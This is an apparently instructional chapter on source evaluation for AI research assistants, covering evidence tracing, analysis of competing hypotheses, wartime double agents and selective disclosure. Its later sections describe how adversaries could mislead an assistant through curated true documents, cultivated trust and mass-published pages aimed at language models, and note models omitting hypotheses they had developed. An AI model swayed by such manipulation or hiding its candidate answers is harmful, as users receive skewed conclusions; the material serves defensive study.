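5. Use one likelihood ratio for each root, and print the count next to the claim.

The assistant has to trace individual claims, not whole documents. A magazine article about a wound dressing might take its healing times from a press release but interview a nurse about how easy the dressing is to change. The article then only repeats the press release on healing times, but the interview is a separate source on ease of use.

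Zhao and colleagues gave their models instructions that help with some difficult cases. Two reporters who separately interview witnesses to the same event provide two roots, while two articles based on the same dataset share one. A page that only summarizes what "multiple outlets" have reported has no root of its own and is grouped with whatever it summarizes. An analyst adds a root by independently verifying a report, but not by paraphrasing it.

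If the purchasing manager asked whether the new dressing speeds healing, the answer might include:

> Seven pages support this claim. Five repeat a press release about one trial, and one describes a separate trial at another hospital. The seventh gives no source. The claim therefore has two known original sources, and possibly a third.

The assistant should save the groups as well as the count. If a journal later retracts the first trial, the assistant can find every page and earlier answer that depended on it. The WMD Commission found that American intelligence agencies had no electronic record of which finished reports relied on which sources, so the reports were hard to correct when a source proved false.

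### Where tracing fails

Anonymous sources are the hardest problem. Two newspapers that each quote "a senior official" may have spoken to two people or to the same one. The assistant should report that there may be one root or two, and do the calculation both ways. Intelligence reports pose the same problem because the text does not always identify the informant.

If five free articles credit the same paywalled newspaper story, the assistant can group them as one source. But without reading the story, it cannot tell whether the newspaper did its own reporting or relied on a press release that the assistant has already counted.

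Automatic tests miss repetition in ordinary journalism more often than in machine-rewritten text. A reporter who works from a press release usually adds a few names and figures, so the article looks new. In 63 pairs of real articles that shared a source, the test for new names and figures detected the repetition in only 17 percent. An assistant that reads the articles for credits and attributions might do better, but only where the reporter included them.

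If a test misses even one copy, the assistant can count one root as two. A test that catches 92 percent of copies will miss at least one of ten 57 percent of the time if its misses are independent (1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57). In practice, the misses may cluster. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite 20 articles ten times each, and their software missed at least one rewrite in 15 percent of these sets, compared with the 46 percent expected if misses were independent. The assistant should still suspect a missed copy when nine articles share a root and a tenth, published the same week, seems unrelated.

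Sources with separate origins can also agree because someone has coordinated them. In the experiment, removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets told the same lie without copying each other.

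## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the procedure and its tests

An AI research assistant that has counted its independent sources still has to decide which explanation they support. According to Heuer, most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, so they stop looking without noticing that the same evidence would fit other explanations just as well.

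Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to break this habit. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, compares each piece of evidence with every one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind, and ACH is now among the best known.

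### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of every possibility. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and any evidence that ought to exist if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
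3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time, and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and set aside evidence that does not help to separate them.
5. Read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is provisionally the most likely.
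6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that the judgement needs to change.

The third step departs most from ordinary practice. Analysts normally look for evidence that supports their favorite hypothesis, which means reading down a single column. Working along the rows means comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, which shows which evidence is diagnostic, or helps distinguish between them. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not what the illness is.

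Heuer also thinks ACH would have helped before India's nuclear tests in 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that an analyst using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding its preparations, and would then have asked whether American intelligence could expect to detect them. That is plausible, but he made the argument after the tests.

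### A ministry stops publishing its grain stocks

In an invented case, a country's agriculture ministry has published its grain stocks every month for years and suddenly stops. A grain trader asks an AI research assistant why. There are three hypotheses:

- Shortage: the ministry is hiding a lack of grain.
- Cuts: the ministry no longer has the staff to compile the figures.
- Surplus: the ministry has a lot of grain to sell abroad, and does not want buyers to know because they would offer less.

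The assistant finds five items of evidence. Each number in the matrix is the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true. A minus marks a probability below one half.

| Evidence | Shortage | Cuts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister says the country has plenty of grain | + 0.9 | + 0.9 | + 0.9 |
| Satellite images show a normal harvest | − 0.4 | + 0.8 | + 0.6 |
| A reporter finds full grain stores in two provinces | − 0.4 | + 0.7 | + 0.9 |
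| Flour prices have risen by a tenth | + 0.8 | + 0.5 | − 0.2 |
| The state grain company has ordered a large shipment of foreign wheat | + 0.8 | − 0.05 | − 0.02 |
| **Number of minuses** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Product of the probabilities** | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| **Probability, starting from equal odds** | 86% | 12% | 2% |

The minister's statement has no diagnostic value, since a minister would say the same in all three cases. Removing that row changes nothing.

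Counting minuses ranks the cuts first, because they have one and each of the other hypotheses has two. Multiplying the probabilities ranks the shortage first, by about 7 to 1 over the cuts. The methods disagree because of the wheat order. A ministry that has only lost some statisticians has no reason to buy foreign wheat, so the one minus against the cuts is much stronger than the two against the shortage. A country can have a normal harvest and still run short, for instance if it exported too much, and two well-supplied provinces are weak evidence about the rest.

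Heuer knew that a plus or minus cannot show degrees of inconsistency. He calls the count a rough ranking, uses a double minus for very strong evidence, and suggests that analysts may write a probability in each cell. In this case, counting the wheat order as a double minus against the cuts and the surplus would leave the shortage and the cuts tied at two. He also insists that analysts make the decision themselves rather than take it from the matrix. Some training courses use a more mechanical version, in which analysts rate each cell from −2 to 2 and add up only the negative numbers.

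Counting minuses is reliable when every minus stands for about the same probability and every plus for about the same higher one, which is seldom true of real evidence. If a minus always stood for 0.2 and a plus for 0.8, each minus in place of a plus would make the product four times smaller, so counting minuses and multiplying probabilities would always give the same ranking.

The count also leaves out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The rise in flour prices gets a plus under both the shortage and the cuts, although it is 1.6 times as likely under the shortage. Vague hypotheses benefit most from this. Suppose someone adds a fourth hypothesis, that the ministry stopped "for political reasons", and gives every item a probability of 0.5 because the phrase could mean almost anything. This hypothesis has no minuses, so it wins the count, although the product of its probabilities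 is 0.031, a third of the shortage's.

Neither score accounts for how common each explanation was before the evidence was considered. If budget cuts usually explain 80 percent of such interruptions, and shortages and surpluses 10 percent each, the same evidence makes the probability 52 percent for cuts and 47 percent for a shortage. An assistant should therefore ask for base rates, or show the result for several possible ones.

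As with the dressing trials, multiplying assumes that the items are independent. If flour prices rose only because traders heard about the wheat order, the two rows are partly the same evidence.

For the sixth step, the assistant can remove one row at a time. Without the wheat order, the cuts lead with 54 percent, followed by the shortage with 25 and the surplus with 21. The case for a shortage therefore depends on one report, and the assistant should check where that report came from and whether the country orders wheat every year. For the eighth step, it could tell the trader to watch for an export ban, which would favor a shortage, or for delays in the ministry's other statistics, which would favor the cuts.

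### Experiments with people

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They asked 24 employees of a large research company what had caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman who rammed the powder bags too hard, a friction spark, and a suicidal gun captain with an incendiary device.

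The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round. Half had worked through a short ACH tutorial and rated every item against all three causes as they read. The others rated the items only at the end. The researchers had arranged the evidence so that friction looked weakest at first and strongest by the end.

ACH did not significantly help people to change their minds. Both groups still gave the most points to the ramming theory after the last round, although nobody can say they were wrong, since investigators never settled the true cause. The researchers then measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a cause and how favorably they rated the next round of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Results differed by experience,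 however:

| Participants | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked as intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Had not | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

The bias was much smaller with ACH among people without analytic experience, but ACH made no significant difference among former and current analysts. Even for beginners, this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the comparison involves 12 people and the researchers had not planned it when they recruited them. Their significance test also treated nine measurements from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

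Cheikes and colleagues mention only one earlier experiment on the method, by Folker in 1999. In that experiment, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one of two problems.

A 2018 experiment measured accuracy instead, using 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it, such as using social media or speaking a certain language. Bayes' rule therefore gave a correct answer, provided that the traits were independent within each tribe. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had just completed their organization's ACH training and followed all eight steps. The others received the training afterwards.

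| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between the traits' rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three differences could be due to chance. For comparison, random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points. The last difference is large. Analysts who used ACH were far better at recognizing which traits were informative, but this did not make their answers more accurate. In the other group, analysts who recognized the informative traits tended to be more accurate.

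The matrix seems to have helped people see which evidence mattered without giving them a good way to combine it. The version of ACH in the experiment added up only inconsistencies and had no step for base rates, although one tribe was nine times as large as another.

A simple correction did more for accuracy than ACH. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. If someone answers 30, 40, 50 and 40, for example, subtracting 15 from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 to 15 points, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. An assistant that multiplies probabilities and rescales the results automatically makes them add up to 100 percent.

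Later experiments were no more encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps and the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. These appear to be the same analysts as in the 2018 experiment, so the two results should count as one. Whitesmith (2019) found that the version of ACH taught to British analysts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people uncertain evidence from sources of varying reliability, and those who used ACH gave no more coherent probabilities than those who used no technique.

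### Replies to the experiments

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that participants in the USS Iowa experiment had little practice. They learned the method from an emailed tutorial, whereas Heuer expected analysts to absorb it gradually until they could apply its basic ideas without all eight steps. The objection is weaker for the 2018 experiment, which used the training that the analysts' own organization provided. If that training is too short, most analysts who use ACH at work are also undertrained.

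The tasks were also artificial. In the 2018 experiment, analysts were given the four possible answers and the exact frequency of every trait, and were told that the detainee was telling the truth. They had no need to look for overlooked hypotheses or missing evidence, which Heuer claims are two of the main things ACH helps analysts do. For the USS Iowa experiment, Cheikes and colleagues discarded any item that they thought confirmed or contradicted more than one cause. This removed evidence that seems to support the favored explanation but also fits others, which is the kind ACH should help with. They add that real analysts may face hundreds or thousands of items, many of them less reliable. It is unclear whether ACH would do better under those conditions, since a larger matrix would also take longer to fill in and leave more room for mistakes.

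The last reply is that ACH is useful even if it does not improve accuracy, because it leaves an audit trail. Heuer promises that the process will be sound, but not that the answer will be correct. If two analysts disagree about the grain figures, they can find the cell where their judgements differ, such as the probability of full grain stores during a shortage, and argue about that. The experiments above did not measure this benefit. An audit trail would be especially valuable to a decision maker who receives an answer from an AI research assistant and has not read the sources.

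An audit trail is useful only if the conclusion depends on it. A person or a language model can decide first and fill in the matrix afterwards. A user can test an assistant by changing an important cell and seeing whether the conclusion changes, as it must if software calculates the conclusion from the cells.

### ACH in language models

The evidence on language models is newer and also mixed. *AgentCDM* (2025) trained models to combine other models' answers using ACH-inspired reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Llama 3 scored 22.5 percentage points higher with this method than when answering alone, and Mistral 7B scored 29.3 points higher. Part of the gain may come from seeing other models' answers. But the trained models also outperformed models that were only prompted to follow ACH, which suggests that an ACH prompt is a poor substitute for training. Both models are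 now old and weak, and a multiple-choice test supplies the hypotheses, which a research assistant usually has to generate.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of how well models generate hypotheses. It uses HypoArena, a set of 988 cases based on scientific papers, company reports, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, the researchers removed the conclusions from the original documents and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. The models did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another language model compared the results in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

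Nine models received higher ratings with the techniques and six received lower ones. The average change was almost exactly zero, but individual models changed a great deal, and the kind of case mattered. These are the average changes for six of the models:

| Model | Scientific cases | Investigative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4 | +11 |
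| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 |

Each model worked in three scientific fields and three investigative ones, which makes 45 comparisons of each kind. The techniques lowered the rating in 34 of the scientific comparisons and raised it in 33 of the investigative ones. This is probably because the models had to give a single hypothesis in the scientific cases, while in the investigative cases they could give any number and were rewarded for a varied set. Techniques that make a model consider alternatives should help when the user needs alternatives, but they may be a distraction when the user wants one well-developed idea.

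Zhong and colleagues also noticed a failure they call candidate compression. Some models developed several plausible hypotheses while working through the techniques, then left most of them out of the final answer. A research assistant could do the same by comparing five explanations in a matrix and reporting only one. Software can prevent this by printing every hypothesis with its probability, as Heuer's seventh step requires.

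These ratings measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, not whether any of them is true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge overall, but agreed with it much less on biomedical cases. The results also combine the effects of all 12 techniques, so they do not show what ACH contributed.

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, describe a system built on ACH alone. It answers questions about future events, such as whether a company's earnings will beat forecasts. A language model first writes a list of signs that would distinguish the possible outcomes. It then rates how strongly each sign points toward or away from each outcome, from −1 to 1, and how clearly each of ten news articles shows the sign, from 0 to 1. The score of an outcome is

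sum over all articles and signs of (weight of the sign × presence in the article × rating for the outcome).

A sign's weight is the variance of its ratings across the outcomes. A sign rated the same for every outcome therefore has a weight of zero, which automates Heuer's advice to set aside undiagnostic evidence. Unlike a count of minuses, the score also includes evidence in favor of an outcome.

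The formula still differs from Bayes' rule in ways that could matter. If all of one sign's ratings are twice as large as another's, its variance is four times as large, so it has eight times the effect on the score. It would have only twice the effect if evidence were added on a logarithmic scale, as in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule. The formula also adds each article to the score separately, so ten reprints of one story would count ten times if they passed the system's filters.

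Aperstein and colleagues conclude in their draft that the method beats ordinary reasoning by language models, but their tables of results are still empty, so there is no evidence for this yet. They estimate that the basic version calls the model about 30 times per question and costs around 20 times as much as asking directly, while a version in which several copies of the model argue for different outcomes costs about 60 times as much. At roughly three cents per question with the small model they chose, even this version is affordable for an important decision.

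*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets a user and a language model work on the same matrix. The model extracts claims and evidence from a set of documents, marks whether each item supports or opposes each claim, and puts the most diagnostic rows at the top. The user can overrule any mark or set an item aside. The program then updates the comparison and labels any earlier summary as out of date.

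In one demonstration, an analyst uses five public reports to ask whether the United States can end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that the evidence fits yes and no almost equally well, because most of it describes facts that both sides accept, such as dependence on China and limited domestic production. The analyst therefore reports that the documents do not settle the question, and lists developments to watch, such as new factories reaching full production. An ordinary summary would probably have described the risks and possible remedies without making clear that the question remained open.

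Another demonstration shows how misleading it can be to count the items for and against a claim. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The program finds 16 items in favor and four against. But 12 of the 16 come from four studies of mice, and the only supporting item from the clinical trial is an explanation of why the drug should work. The trial found no additional benefit. The researcher ends up with a narrower claim, that the redesign reduces side effects in mice while still acting against tumors.

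Vink and colleagues also showed the program to a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. They liked being able to trace arguments to their sources and return to them later. Their feedback gives some support to the argument that ACH is useful as an audit trail. The researchers did not test whether people reach better conclusions with the program.

The experiments suggest dividing the work between a model and ordinary software. ACH seems to help people recognize informative evidence, but they combine it badly with or without ACH. Structured techniques can help models propose a range of explanations. An assistant could therefore ask a model for the hypotheses and the probability in each cell, one cell at a time, and leave the multiplication to the software. The probabilities would still be a model's guesses, so the software should also vary them and report whether the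 leading hypothesis changes. Someone would have to test this design against a model that simply answers the question, since good results on the separate parts do not guarantee a better answer.

### Evidence that never enters the matrix

ACH cannot repair source selection bias, because it considers only the evidence that someone has already found. Suppose the only report of the wheat order appeared in a trade journal that the assistant's search tool does not cover. The assistant would fill in the other four rows correctly and calculate a probability of 54 percent for budget cuts, and a reader who checked every cell would find no mistake.

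The same would happen with the four favorable trials of the wound dressing. A matrix would correctly show no minuses under "the dressing works" and four under "the dressing is useless".

Heuer's second step helps if the assistant uses it like a collection plan, giving a row to each kind of document that ought to exist and reporting a gap where it cannot search. The assistant can also use the matrix to decide what to look for next, since a document that would be likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under another is worth more effort than one more article that fits them all.

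Another option is to treat the selection itself as a hypothesis, by adding a column for "useless, and the unfavorable trials are hidden". Finding four favorable trials is much more likely under this hypothesis than under plain "useless", so the evidence for the dressing would look weaker. (Analysts who suspect deception use a version of ACH that adds such hypotheses deliberately.)

The extra column only works if someone thinks to add it, and the assistant still needs information from outside the matrix about roughly how many trials exist and who chose the ones it found.

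## Deceiving with true reports

An adversary may have chosen the documents that an assistant finds, even if every document is accurate. Intelligence services have long deceived one another this way, using a controlled source, which reports what the adversary chooses, true or false. The adversary first sends true information, called feed material, which is often trivial or arrives too late to use. Once the victim trusts the source, the adversary can add a few false reports or keep sending only true ones, chosen to mislead.

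### Britain's Double-Cross System

The best-documented example comes from the Second World War, when Britain's security service, MI5, caught German spies and had many of them keep reporting to Germany under its direction. Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run the operation, wrote an internal report on it in 1945, which the government later let him publish as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). He claims that for most of the war Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country."

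According to Masterman, "a long period of truthful reporting is usually a necessary preliminary" to deception. If the Germans asked an agent about an aircraft, the agent had to give an answer that would hold up against aerial photographs, newspapers and prisoners' statements. But an answer that revealed too much could do more harm than the agent's work would ever make up for. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee met every week to decide which true information the agents could send. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, which is a double cross.

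MI5 also made the agents' reports look like the work of real spies. If the Germans wanted to know about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and reported what a cautious spy would have seen. The committee compared the agents' messages to make sure they didn't contradict one another on facts the Germans could check, or resemble one another too closely. An analyst in Berlin who looked for independent confirmation would therefore have found reports that seemed to confirm one another independently, although one committee had approved them all.

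German officers had their own reason to keep believing their agents, because their prestige depended on the agents they had recruited. When colleagues doubted an agent, the officer who had recruited that agent was usually the chief defender.

### One agent's messages before and after D-Day

The most successful of the agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named GARBO, who had joined German intelligence to work against it. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer invented 27 subagents, each with a life story.

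In November 1942, one of these imaginary subagents reported that a convoy had left Scotland in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true, and the ships were on their way to invade North Africa. MI5 had the letter postmarked before the landings but timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent".

MI5 repeated the trick for the invasion of Normandy on June 6, 1944. GARBO told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three o'clock that morning reporting that troops were leaving for France. The German radio operator was not listening then. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, writes that the Germans in Madrid did not decode and forward the message until 6:08, after the bombardment had begun. GARBO complained about the negligence, and his reputation rose because he had tried to warn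 them. On June 8 he began to report on units that had landed, choosing ones that the German army in Normandy had already identified.

Just before midnight on June 8, GARBO falsely reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest England. He based this on a partly fictitious American army group waiting in southeast England. Masterman adds that GARBO claimed the Allies had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when they had about 50.

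The true part of the report made the false part more believable. As real units reached France, the Germans learned from prisoners that GARBO and other agents had described those units correctly, so they also believed in the imaginary units supposedly still in England. On June 11, officials in Berlin noted that every report from GARBO in the past week had proved correct.

Other agents helped by leaving things out. One who spent her weekends in Bristol reported that she saw hardly any troop movements in southwest England. American officers later used the same method in France. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes an agent in Marseille who could not credibly report on troop movements himself, but who supported another agent's false account of them by not refuting it.

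The effect of GARBO's message is harder to establish. Hitler received it on the evening of June 9, and by the next morning he had canceled an armored division's move to Normandy. But Tavares notes that a German agent in Stockholm, whom Britain did not control, had reached the same conclusion about Calais. The Allies also used fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft, and Masterman thought it pointless to ask which part of the plan had contributed most. He writes that the threat held seven divisions near Calais for two weeks, while MI5 puts the number at 21 through July and August.

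The story also qualifies Masterman's rule about truthful reporting, because an adversary only needs to tell the truth about things the victim can check. Before GARBO reached England, he spent nine months in Lisbon inventing reports from a guidebook and a few reference works, and the Germans trusted those too.

### What a good record proves

An analyst who rates sources by their record would have rated GARBO excellent. If someone checks the reports, a source's record helps to distinguish careful sources from careless ones and ones that make things up, but it does little to distinguish an honest source from a patient deceiver.

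Suppose an honest source is right 90 percent of the time. If the adversary lets a controlled source be right equally often, any record is equally likely from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the controlled source is instead always right while it is earning trust, ten correct reports in a row are slight evidence of control, because the controlled source is certain to produce them and the honest source has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of doing so.

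Now let the source name the place of an invasion. There are two candidates, Calais and Normandy, and the analyst sees a 10 percent chance that the source is controlled. An honest source names the right place 90 percent of the time, and a controlled one always names the wrong place. The likelihood ratio of a report that names Calais is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3.

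With no risk of control, the ratio would have been 9.

Confirmation from other agents is worth even less than it seems. Three honest and independent agents who all name Calais have a combined ratio of 9³ = 729. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the same service controls all three, the ratio is

(0.9 × 0.9³) / (0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1) = 0.656/0.101, or about 6.5.

However many agents agree, it can never exceed 9, because there is always a 10 percent chance that they are all lying together.

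A deceiver takes a risk too. If the Germans had realized that the agents were under British control, they could have read the messages "in reverse", as Masterman puts it, and concluded that the attack would not come at Calais. So the British used only their most trusted agents to send the central parts of the story.

### The Soviet-controlled reports

The Soviet Union ran a similar operation against the CIA. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began telling the Soviets in 1985 which of their citizens were working for the agency. John Deutch, the agency's director, said in his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that this let the Soviets pass "carefully selected 'feed' material" to the United States through agents they controlled.

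CIA officers knew or suspected that some of these agents were under Soviet control, but distributed the agents' reports anyway. CIA rules allowed this if the reports carried a clear warning. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* describes 95 reports from double agents and other questionable sources that the agency distributed between 1986 and 1994, often without revealing its doubts. At least 35 came from known double agents.

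Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that 11 of the reports went to presidents without proper disclosure. Most went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one went to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office. A month later, Deutch put the number at three, according to Risen in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*.

The harm is also in dispute. Specter said at first that the reports had exaggerated Soviet strength and led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons, but later spoke more cautiously. His counterpart in the House, Larry Combest, saw no evidence that the information was false. He thought the Soviets had sent genuine material to build up their agents' credentials, and that no single decision had resulted from it. Deutch took a middle position, saying that the effect on weapons programs ranged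 from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", and that the Soviets had not maneuvered American arms negotiators into any major concession.

The Soviet motive is also uncertain. In *The CIA*, a 1995 newspaper commentary, Powers doubts that the Soviets wanted to look stronger, since an arms race was helping to bankrupt them. He suggests that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, may have been trying to undermine the country's leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. This is speculation, but it shows how hard it is to correct for a deception without knowing its purpose.

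Combest's argument would not show that the reports were harmless, even if all of them were genuine. Suppose Soviet laboratories were working on ten new missiles, of which three performed well and seven failed. Accurate documents about only the three would give the Pentagon an inflated view of Soviet technology. The officers who passed on the controlled reports apparently thought they had screened out the disinformation, but screening for false statements cannot detect selective disclosure. Nobody can measure the effect from the 95 reports alone, because it depends on what the Soviets held back.

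### Deceptions that fit what the victim believes

Hitler had thought all along that Calais was the most likely landing place, so the Allies only had to keep him from changing his mind. A 1980 CIA study of 232 military engagements found that deception fitted what the victim already believed in 110 of 131 cases.

| Deception and the victim's beliefs | Cases | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
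| Fitted them | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not fit them | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this difference. If a general already thinks Calais is four times as likely as Normandy, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 raises the probability of Calais from 80 to 94 percent. If the general gives Calais only a 10 percent chance, the same report raises it to 32 percent, and most of the defenders will stay in Normandy.

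However, the sample probably overstates how often deception works. Surprise followed in 123 of the 131 cases, or 94 percent. Historians are more likely to write about a trick that succeeded than about one that the victim never noticed, so the collection may suffer from source selection bias. Knowing how a battle ended may also make it easier to conclude that the loser had believed the wrong thing from the start. And 21 cases are so few that if two more had ended in surprise, the share would have been 90 percent instead of 81. The study is better evidence that deceivers usually play to existing beliefs than that doing so makes them much more successful.

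An AI research assistant has existing beliefs too, and an adversary can discover them by asking it questions. In Chen and Koudas's experiment, a model was far more likely to search for brands it would have recommended anyway. An adversary could supply true documents that support a model's first guess, and the model would have little reason to look further.

### The arithmetic of selective truth

A deceiver can avoid the risk of lying by sending only true reports. Suppose the manufacturer of the wound dressing has run ten small tests of whether it reduces pain, and six were favorable and four were not. A test has a 60 percent chance of a favorable result if the dressing reduces pain and a 40 percent chance if it does not. A favorable result is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the dressing reduces pain, and an unfavorable result is 1.5 times as likely if it does not.

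The manufacturer publishes only the six favorable tests. A reader who takes them at face value multiplies the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 92 percent. With the four unfavorable tests included, the multiplier is 1.5⁶ × (1/1.5)⁴ = 2.25, and the probability rises only to 69 percent.

If the reader knows that the manufacturer publishes every favorable test and no others, the number of tests is all that is missing.

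| Tests that took place | Tests withheld | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 10 | 4 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 0.44 | 31% |

A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can still allow for unreported ones. If six tests and ten tests seem equally likely beforehand, the ratio is about 2.6, much closer to 2.25 than to 11.4, because the published results are evidence that more than six tests were run. Six favorable results out of six would be rare even for a dressing that works, whereas six out of ten would be common.

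A clever manufacturer might also publish one of the unfavorable tests. The reader would then compute 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is still more than three times the correct figure. But the page would look more honest, because a reader checking it for bias would find a reported failure.

### What to conclude from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why selective disclosure should, in theory, often fail. Suppose ten manufacturers make dressings with quality scores from 1 to 10. Each manufacturer knows its score and can prove it at no cost, but can't fake one.

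If ten manufacturers with scores from 1 to 10 all stay silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 5.5. Those with scores from 6 to 10 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent manufacturers have scores from 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. The average among those still silent drops to 2, so the manufacturer with 3 publishes, followed by the one with 2. Only the manufacturer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so a buyer who understands this will treat silence as a sign of that score.

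This reasoning works only if the buyer knows that each manufacturer has a score and could publish it cheaply. If some manufacturers never tested their dressings, the buyer can't tell whether a silent one has a bad result or none at all. Trial registries are useful because they let readers see that a result ought to exist.

People are also less skeptical than the theory requires. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) cites experiments by Jin and colleagues (2021) and Farina and colleagues (2026) as evidence that readers correct too little for what a sender leaves out, though the experiments do not show that readers ignore selection completely. The car mechanics Heuer described similarly allowed for only half of the faults missing from their diagram, although nobody had an interest in misleading them.

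Cao and Sun show that hearing from both sides can fail to correct for selective reporting. In their example, one fifth of the available observations have the value 9 and four fifths have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the reader's estimate to be high and shows only 9s, while the other wants it to be low and shows only 4s. If each side gets half the page, the reader's average is 6.5. Every observation is true, but the equal split gives the rare 9s as much weight as the common 4s.

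Cao and Sun's solution is to give every observation its own slot in advance and leave the slot empty if its owner withholds the result. With 50 slots on each side, the first advocate shows ten 9s and the second shows forty 4s. The average is now (10 × 9 + 40 × 4)/50 = 5, even though the reader has not corrected for selection. The method works in this example because both sides draw on the same kind of evidence and neither can move an unused slot's weight to a better result. It also requires someone to know in advance which studies exist.

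Language models that try to be balanced could easily produce the 6.5. If an assistant finds forty studies against a treatment and ten in favor, and summarizes three from each side, its answer will look fair but overstate the case for the treatment. It should report how many studies it found on each side and how many it expected to find.

### Why checking every claim is not enough

Most automatic checks on an assistant's answer examine one sentence or one document at a time, so all six favorable tests would pass them, as would the four favorable infection trials. Rating the source and counting evidence roots would also miss the selection if the assistant applied them only to what it had found. The manufacturer may have an excellent record of accurate claims, and the six tests count as six roots because they are separate experiments.

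Remembering which sources have been reliable could even make matters worse, because it gives an adversary a reason to build a good record. A manufacturer could run a website with accurate advice on cleaning wounds and changing bandages, where it has no reason to mislead. After a year the assistant might rate the site highly and extend that trust to its pages on the manufacturer's own product. The British built GARBO's credibility in a similar way, by letting him report a real convoy too late for the Germans to act on it. The assistant should therefore record whether a source's past claims went against the source's interests, since a true report that did the source no harm is weak evidence that it will be honest when it has more to gain by lying.

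### Flooding the web with falsehood

Another way to mislead an assistant is to publish so many false pages that its searches keep finding them. The usual example is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing more than three million articles a year. Few people read them, so the nonprofit suspected that they were meant to reach language models.

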